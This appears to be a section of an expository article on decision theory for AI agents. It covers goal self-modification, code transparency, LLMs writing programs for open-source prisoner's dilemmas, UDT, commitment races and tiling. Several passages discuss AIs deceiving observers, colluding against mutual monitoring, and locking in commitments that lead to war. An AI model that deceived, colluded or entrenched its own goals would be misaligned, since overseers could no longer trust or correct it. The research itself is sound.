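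Miller and colleagues argue that changing its goals so that it keeps promises can serve an AGI's original goals, because others respond to the change. The AGI couldn't simply keep its promises without the change, since its original goals would lead it to break them once Alice had played Nice. They conclude that an AGI will usually change its goals only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe the change.

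The ability to rewrite oneself can also make trust harder to earn. People often keep promises to protect their reputation, but an AGI that breaks a promise could regain trust by publicly changing its utility function. That gives it less reason to fear a bad reputation, so others can rely less on that fear to make it keep its promises. Declining to make the change can also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare the change to a spell that compels the caster to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it before a business negotiation, people would distrust anyone who didn't.

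Being unable to lie can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it is unsure. An AGI that everyone knows can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the AGI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 1 when the fields are raided, an AGI that can't lie loses 5 on average. An AGI known to be able to lie always loses 1, because the attacker stays unsure.

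Protecting an old goal can also conflict with gaining trust. Suppose an AGI that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their shared goal, they will agree. The first AGI would then oppose what it originally wanted, after two changes that each seemed worthwhile.

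An agent that replaces its original goal with one it shares with an ally could still refuse any later change that is bad by the original goal. But if the old goal makes it easier for the agent to abandon the shared one, the ally has less reason to trust it. The ally may also worry that a hidden mechanism will restore the old goal.

Miller and colleagues' argument is theoretical and assumes an agent whose goals take the form of a utility function that others can identify. It gives good reason to think that some agents would want to make their commitments visible, but whether they could is a separate problem.

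### Showing which code will run

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could show others its code, or rewrite its code so that its goals are easier to find. A group of AGIs could also submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. This would protect their other secrets, but they would all have to trust the program.

An agent doesn't have to make all of its code easy to read. The business program could put its choice of boxes in a short routine that anyone can check, and keep the rest of its code private. People who check it would still need to know that the private code can't bypass or replace the routine.

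Showing someone a program also doesn't prove that this program will run. The problem doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's set-up, because the same computer compares the texts and runs them. But when the agent runs on its owner's machine, the owner could show the predictor one program and run another. Some processors can produce a signed report that identifies the software loaded on them, a technique called remote attestation. This could help a predictor who trusts the processor's manufacturer, but the predictor must still work out what the software will do and whether anyone can change it after the report and before the agent acts. The owner might also have a second program on another machine that collects the transparent box.

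An agent's behaviour also provides evidence. Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI's actions would constantly reveal parts of its utility function, because to mislead observers it would have to act against its own interests. This evidence is weaker when the benefit of deception is large and comes all at once. For example, a program that intends to take both boxes on Wednesday loses nothing by behaving well on Monday and Tuesday.

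Duclaux and colleagues study this kind of limited access, such as when someone can question an AI model without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or when two agents know only that they belong to the same family of models. In their framework, each program receives probabilities for which program the other player has submitted. If those probabilities always identify the right program, this is Tennenholtz's game. If they never depend on what the other player submits, the players are in effect choosing acts in the original game.

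In the cases in between, whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on which changes each program can detect in the other. Suppose both players have programs that cooperate, but one player can switch to a program that defects without changing the probabilities the other program receives. The other program will still cooperate, so the player who switches gets 3 instead of 2. Cooperation is then not an equilibrium, no matter how much else the players know about each other.

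In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could support. It also increased the amount that emerged under replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Duclaux and colleagues also see a risk in this, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that can make believable promises to each other may collude instead.

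### Language models that submit programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write programs for such games. They first gave a model the source code of each of 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

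The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. To check that models weren't relying on informative names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and disguised the class names, and o4-mini's accuracy was 88.0 per cent. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was 84.2 per cent, or about 38 mistakes in 239 programs. Asking a model to reason step by step often raised its accuracy a great deal, in Mistral Small's case from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Models were less accurate at predicting programs that make random choices.

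These scores show that models available in 2025 could often follow what a program does, but not that they could identify a trustworthy partner. The test would classify a program as cooperative even if it cooperated for ten rounds and defected in the eleventh, or if it exploited only opponents that sometimes defect.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense. In each of ten stages, both agents submitted a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds while able to read each other's code. Before writing its next program, each agent could inspect its opponent's previous one and the history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

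Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive when it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs mainly to mislead their opponents, but they didn't do substantially better than those opponents. Opponents exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately.

The agents can commit within a stage but not between stages, because a program can't change during its ten rounds and its author can replace it before the next ten. The programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler and relied more on how the opponent had behaved. This makes sense in a repeated game, where players can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The cooperation in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about commitment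 through code. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with and without a chance for agents to rewrite their code after the opponent reads it, would test Halperin's objection more directly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate how a population of the three types would change over time. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

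## What follows for the design of decision procedures

A commenter on *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* accepts Halperin's advice to commit before the forecast and applies it to building an AI. The designer chooses in advance, so by Halperin's reasoning the designer should want a program that will take one box. But the designer has to install an algorithm, and one that estimates the utility of each available act and picks the best will take both boxes. The commenter asks which algorithm would take one box, and how to make it general and efficient.

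### Four answers to the designer

The designer could install CDT and leave the program free to rewrite itself, or give a CDT program a limited commitment device, such as an escrow deposit that it loses if it breaks a named promise before a stated date. The designer could also install a rule that selects whole policies from the start, such as UDT.

Halperin would change the incentives around the agent rather than the agent itself. He thinks the goal should be a system of rules under which the socially best act is also the best act for each agent, whether human or machine. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a law could fine anyone $5,000 for taking the transparent box.

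The table shows how each answer does if the designer installs the program on Sunday and it faces the boxes on Wednesday. The last column covers McClennen's game, with the program as the player called Column.

| | Prediction after installation | Prediction before installation | A case nobody foresaw | A partner who cannot read the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, free to rewrite itself | One box, if it rewrites itself in time | Both boxes | Both boxes, unless an earlier general rewrite covers the case | Exploits, so gets no trust |
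| CDT with an escrow account | One box, if it makes the deposit in time | Both boxes | Both boxes | Cooperates and gets trust |
| UDT | One box | One box | One box, if its prior is sensible | Exploits, so gets no trust |
| CDT with a fine | One box, if the predictor expects the fine | One box, if the predictor expected the fine | Depends on how general the law is | Cooperates and gets trust |

If the predictor reads the code on Tuesday, all four programs can average about $990,000. The first rewrites itself on Monday, when it learns about the boxes. The second deposits $5,000, which it gets back on Thursday if it hasn't taken the transparent box. If the predictor reads the code on Sunday night, both act too late and average $11,000. UDT needs no time to prepare, and the fine works as long as the predictor knows about it.

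In the second column, the predictor studies the designer's plans on Saturday, predicts what the finished program will do, and fills the boxes that day. By Monday a CDT program can no longer influence this forecast, so it takes both boxes, as Son of CDT would. UDT takes one box and averages $990,000. A fine that was already law on Saturday works just as well, because a law can predate the program. An unexpected law that takes effect on Monday makes things worse, since the program will then leave $1,000 behind and usually find the other box empty.

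The commenter's argument also has a gap, because the designer chooses before the program does but after this predictor made its forecast on Saturday. A designer who reasons causally on Sunday would therefore prefer a program that takes both boxes from this predictor but only one from predictors that make their forecasts later. Whether to install UDT or Son of CDT depends on which decision theory the designer already uses, even though the designer chooses in advance.

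In the third column, the predictor reads the code on Tuesday and the boxes appear without warning on Wednesday. A CDT program that has made only edits for specific other problems will take both boxes, as will one whose deposit covers some other promise. A program that rewrote itself on Monday to follow the best policy in all later problems will take one box, because that rewrite also covers problems it did not foresee. UDT will also take one box, provided that it can recognise the problem and its prior gave such problems reasonable weight.

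In McClennen's game, if Row can't predict Column's policy, Row's trust can't depend on that policy, so a Column running UDT will exploit a trusting Row just as one running CDT will. Row expects this and withholds its trust, so each gets 2. If Column posts a deposit worth 2, forfeited if it exploits Row, its payoff for exploiting Row falls from 4 to 2. Column then cooperates, because cooperating gets it 3, and Row only has to check the deposit. A legal fine of the same size gives every program this incentive, and Row only has to know the law.

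UDT therefore works best when others can predict the program itself, and deposits and fines work best when others can see only its incentives. A designer can use both, since a UDT program can also make deposits. But deposits and fines depend on someone else's commitment power. The escrow agent has to keep the money if the program breaks its promise, and a court has to impose the fine even if everyone involved would by then prefer to waive it. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example lacks this kind of commitment power. Most designers also can't write laws, so Halperin's answer is more useful to governments than to the person who asked the question.

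### Policies based on an ignorant prior

UDT does well against Saturday's predictor because it never re-evaluates its policies based on what it has learned. This can lead to large losses if its prior is poor.

Ordinary ignorance needn't be a problem, because a policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If the final toss lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid after heads.

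Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads, so the chance of another head is 11 in 12. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, paying has an expected value of (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, or about −$0.83, so a UDT agent refuses. If the predictor's payment instead depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice results it might have seen, a UDT agent ignores the ten heads and pays. A UDT agent therefore uses evidence when the predictor's forecast takes the same evidence into account.

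The real trouble comes from possibilities that the agent should have dismissed long ago. Demski has described an imaginary world of lizards who reward agents for not being updateless on Earth. Suppose the business program's prior gives a 1 per cent chance to living among lizards who pay $100 million to any program that would take both boxes on Earth. With a 99 per cent predictor on Earth, the two policies score as follows:

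- Take one box: 0.99 × $990,000 = $980,100
- Take both boxes: 0.99 × $11,000 + 0.01 × $100,000,000 = $1,010,890

UDT takes both boxes, and keeps doing so no matter how much evidence it gathers that it lives on Earth. Imaginary worlds that reward the opposite behaviour may partly cancel the effect of those that reward taking both boxes, but nothing guarantees that they cancel it completely.

Real programs also start out ignorant about mathematics, because they haven't had time to compute what follows from what they know. Demski and colleagues point out that such an agent's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so it is doubtful that the agent should do what would have seemed best under those beliefs.

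Demski's remedy, open-minded UDT, lets the agent revise its prior as it works out which prior it ought to have. He argues for this from the designer's position. Suppose the designer has narrowed the acceptable priors to two, one of which would lead to disaster, and the AI will be able to discover which is right. The designer would want the AI to switch to the right one when it finds out, rather than keep compromising between the two.

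In one version, the open-minded agent applies UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier date, and that date gradually moves forward. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and the predictor asks for $100 every week because of that toss. An agent using ordinary UDT keeps paying forever, but the open-minded agent pays only until the beliefs it is using include the result of the toss.

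Demski also suggests treating the agent's possible selves as bargaining with each other. In his toy example, the agent starts with $500 and the predictor will ask for $100 five times. Paying *k* times leaves the agent with $500 − $100*k* after tails and $500 + $10,000*k* after heads. UDT maximizes the average of these amounts, so it pays all five times and has nothing left after tails. If the agent instead maximizes their product, a standard way of modelling a fair bargain, it pays twice, because $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than the $200 × $30,500 it would get by paying three times.

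Such an agent can foresee that it will eventually act against the policy its original prior favoured, so it may want to rewrite itself now to prevent later revisions, just as a CDT agent wants to stop itself from taking both boxes. Open-mindedness reduces the damage from a bad prior by bringing back some of the time inconsistency that UDT was meant to remove.

### A possibility that the agent never considered

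A prior can also leave something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. The table gives one driver's payoffs. The −0.5 for both swerving is illustrative, and the other payoffs follow the paper's example.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
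|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dare | 0 | −10 |

Alice sees what the other driver does before she chooses, but the other driver has already predicted how she will respond. If her policy is to always dare, the other driver will swerve and she will get 0. If her policy is to swerve when the other driver dares, the other driver will dare and she will get −1. Alice therefore adopts the first policy.

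Alice has overlooked the possibility that the other driver is crazy and will dare no matter what she does. If the probability of this is *p*, always daring is worth −10*p*, so swerving is better if *p* is above 1 in 10. She now sees the other driver dare, which her plan had treated as impossible, and realizes that the driver might be crazy.

A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan and may crash. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of one half, her expected payoff is −5 for going straight and −1 for swerving, so she swerves. If she decides on 5 per cent, the expected payoff for going straight rises to −0.5, so she keeps going even though the other car is coming straight at her. An agent with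 full discretion would swerve in either case.

Here too, open-mindedness can leave an agent worse off. A sane driver who can predict Alice may dare on purpose so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves, which gives her −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues accept this because an agent that refuses to be exploited has to follow a policy it now considers bad. They also give three reasons why an open-minded agent might choose to close its mind: a fixed policy may take less computation, the agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, and others may find a fixed policy easier to predict. For this last reason, even an updateless agent has a use for commitment power.

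### Commitment races

Committing early can benefit an agent even if it hasn't finished thinking. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences will therefore want to commit as soon as possible, and may commit to something disastrous.

Suppose each driver in the game above can either immediately commit to daring or wait to see what the other does. If one commits and the other waits, the one who waits swerves. If both wait, they have time to make an enforceable agreement to both swerve. Let *r* be the probability that the other driver commits immediately. Committing is worth −10*r*, and waiting is worth −*r* − 0.5(1 − *r*).

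| Chance that the other driver is committing now | Value of committing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.10 | −0.51 |
| 5% | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| 10% | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| 100% | −10.00 | −1.00 |

Committing is better if *r* is below 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. If both drivers estimate *r* at 1 per cent, both commit and each gets −10. Each choice is sensible given the estimate, but the estimate is wrong. Two copies of the same program are especially likely to make this mistake together, because if one commits, so does the other.

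Kokotajlo says that "first" here refers to what an agent knows when it commits more than to clock time. An agent gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so it has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other side. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents may hurry to do that too. In his example, two AIs each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different standards for fair demands. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war.

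The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a simpler case in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has, so their successors together demand 120 per cent.

People seldom get into this much trouble, partly because they are bad at committing themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how that would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. A program might make such a commitment just by editing its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and an agent that understands them as well as he does has a reason to be careful. But a less careful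 agent may commit first while the careful one is still thinking.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent can protect itself by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. A few days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The author now claims only that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

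Decision theorists have also discussed making commitments expire. If the two AIs' demands for 60 per cent lapse before the AIs meet, they can bargain using everything they have learned since. Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts, but it doesn't end the race to commit first in Chicken. A commitment that expires before the cars meet has no influence, because the other driver can wait for it to lapse, and one that lasts until they meet can still cause a crash. The expiry date is also hard to choose, since a short commitment gives up benefits and a long one keeps the agent bound to a decision it made when it knew less.

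Another proposal is a waiting period. Each agent registers its commitment publicly, and the commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. If both drivers register "dare", the one who registered second can make its final decision depend on the first driver's, and swerve if the first driver doesn't back down. They then get 0 and −1 instead of −10 each. This works only if agents can't make believable commitments anywhere else. Agents that can edit their own code and show it to others can easily commit without the register, which makes their commitments hard to regulate.

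The Center on Long-Term Risk wants researchers to concentrate on commitments that help agents cooperate, in particular "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how agents will interact that leave every party at least as well off, however the interaction would otherwise have gone. For example, two AIs might agree to settle incompatible demands in some way less destructive than war. It is hard to do this without making either side bolder in its demands. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards, which would suit partners who can't read each other's code.

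### Properties that last through self-modification

A designer who installs UDT will also want to know whether the program will keep using it. According to Demski and colleagues, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time. They define this in terms of trust. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. This trust can depend on which modifications are available. The same definition covers people trusting an AI, and an AI being content to let people make their own decisions about it.

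Causal decision theory (CDT) fails to tile in Newcomb's problem, meaning that an agent using it would not choose to keep it. Before the prediction is made, the agent would prefer to become one that will take only one box. Updateless decision theory (UDT) seems likely to tile more reliably, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that it does. They offer several proofs, which they describe as mathematical sketches, for two versions of UDT.

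UDT 1.0 chooses a separate act for each observation, whereas the later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. An agent using UDT 1.0 can choose badly because it scores each act using its prior probabilities while remaining uncertain about what it would do after other observations. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If an agent using UDT 1.0 thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $3.50 and green $3, so it presses red. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the policies and presses green both times.

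The proof for UDT 1.1 assumes "policy fairness", meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its effective behaviour and not on whether it edited itself to produce that behaviour. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy makes the same outward moves without the rewrite and then does whatever the edited code would have done. Under policy fairness, the two policies have the same payoff, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Newcomb's problem satisfies this condition if the predictor responds only to which boxes the program will take. The theorem therefore applies to a case that Everitt and colleagues' result about goal preservation excludes.

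Policy fairness fails, however, if some programs are easier to read than others. Suppose Row can't follow UDT's calculations but can check a ten-line program that cooperates. UDT gets 2 if it stays as it is and 3 if it replaces itself with the ten-line program, so it strictly prefers to replace itself. A designer who expects UDT to deal with partners of limited ability can't rely on this theorem to show that UDT won't replace itself.

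Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for a different reason. UDT 1.1 never has to trust a later decision because it works out its response to every situation in advance, in a single calculation, but no realistic agent could do this. They want a proof that holds even when the agent can't predict exactly what it will do later.

UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, but it needs stronger assumptions. One proof adds to policy fairness the assumption that the agent never falls into traps like the red button. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its choices are good. A second proof replaces both assumptions with five narrower ones:

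- Each rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and can't force another rewrite.
- A rewrite is worth the same as responding in the new way without having made the edit.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, though not which acts this will lead to.
- The agent is certain that the best response to one observation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of responses to that observation and another.
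- When the agent expects to make its part of the best pair of choices, it values this at least as highly as if it knew which choices those were.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They expect others can relax the limit on rewrites but not remove it, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

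The assumption that a rewrite is worth the same as the later choice is also questionable. A person who programs an AI today probably reasons much as other people do, whereas the AI's own decision a thousand years later may resemble the decisions of other AIs. If an agent treats its choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, writing an act into the code now may have a different value from choosing the same act later. The proofs also show only that UDT doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself. It could be indifferent and do so anyway, although even a slight disadvantage to editing would rule that out.

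A later web paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the chess player's foresight. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices by some amount *ε*, and argues that the agent then prefers any rewrite by at most *ε*. For certain learning agents, it argues that the error, averaged over time, falls to zero. The main version still assumes that what the agent does in one situation has no bearing on the probability of what it does in another, though the paper explores ways to drop this assumption.

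If the proofs are correct, they make tiling plausible for agents that can't foresee their own choices. But an agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making large errors. An agent that badly misjudges a rewrite in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only four such errors in the first thousand rounds, and the proportion keeps falling. That may be good enough for an agent whose edits can be reversed, but an agent that can make permanent changes might stop using UDT after a single error.
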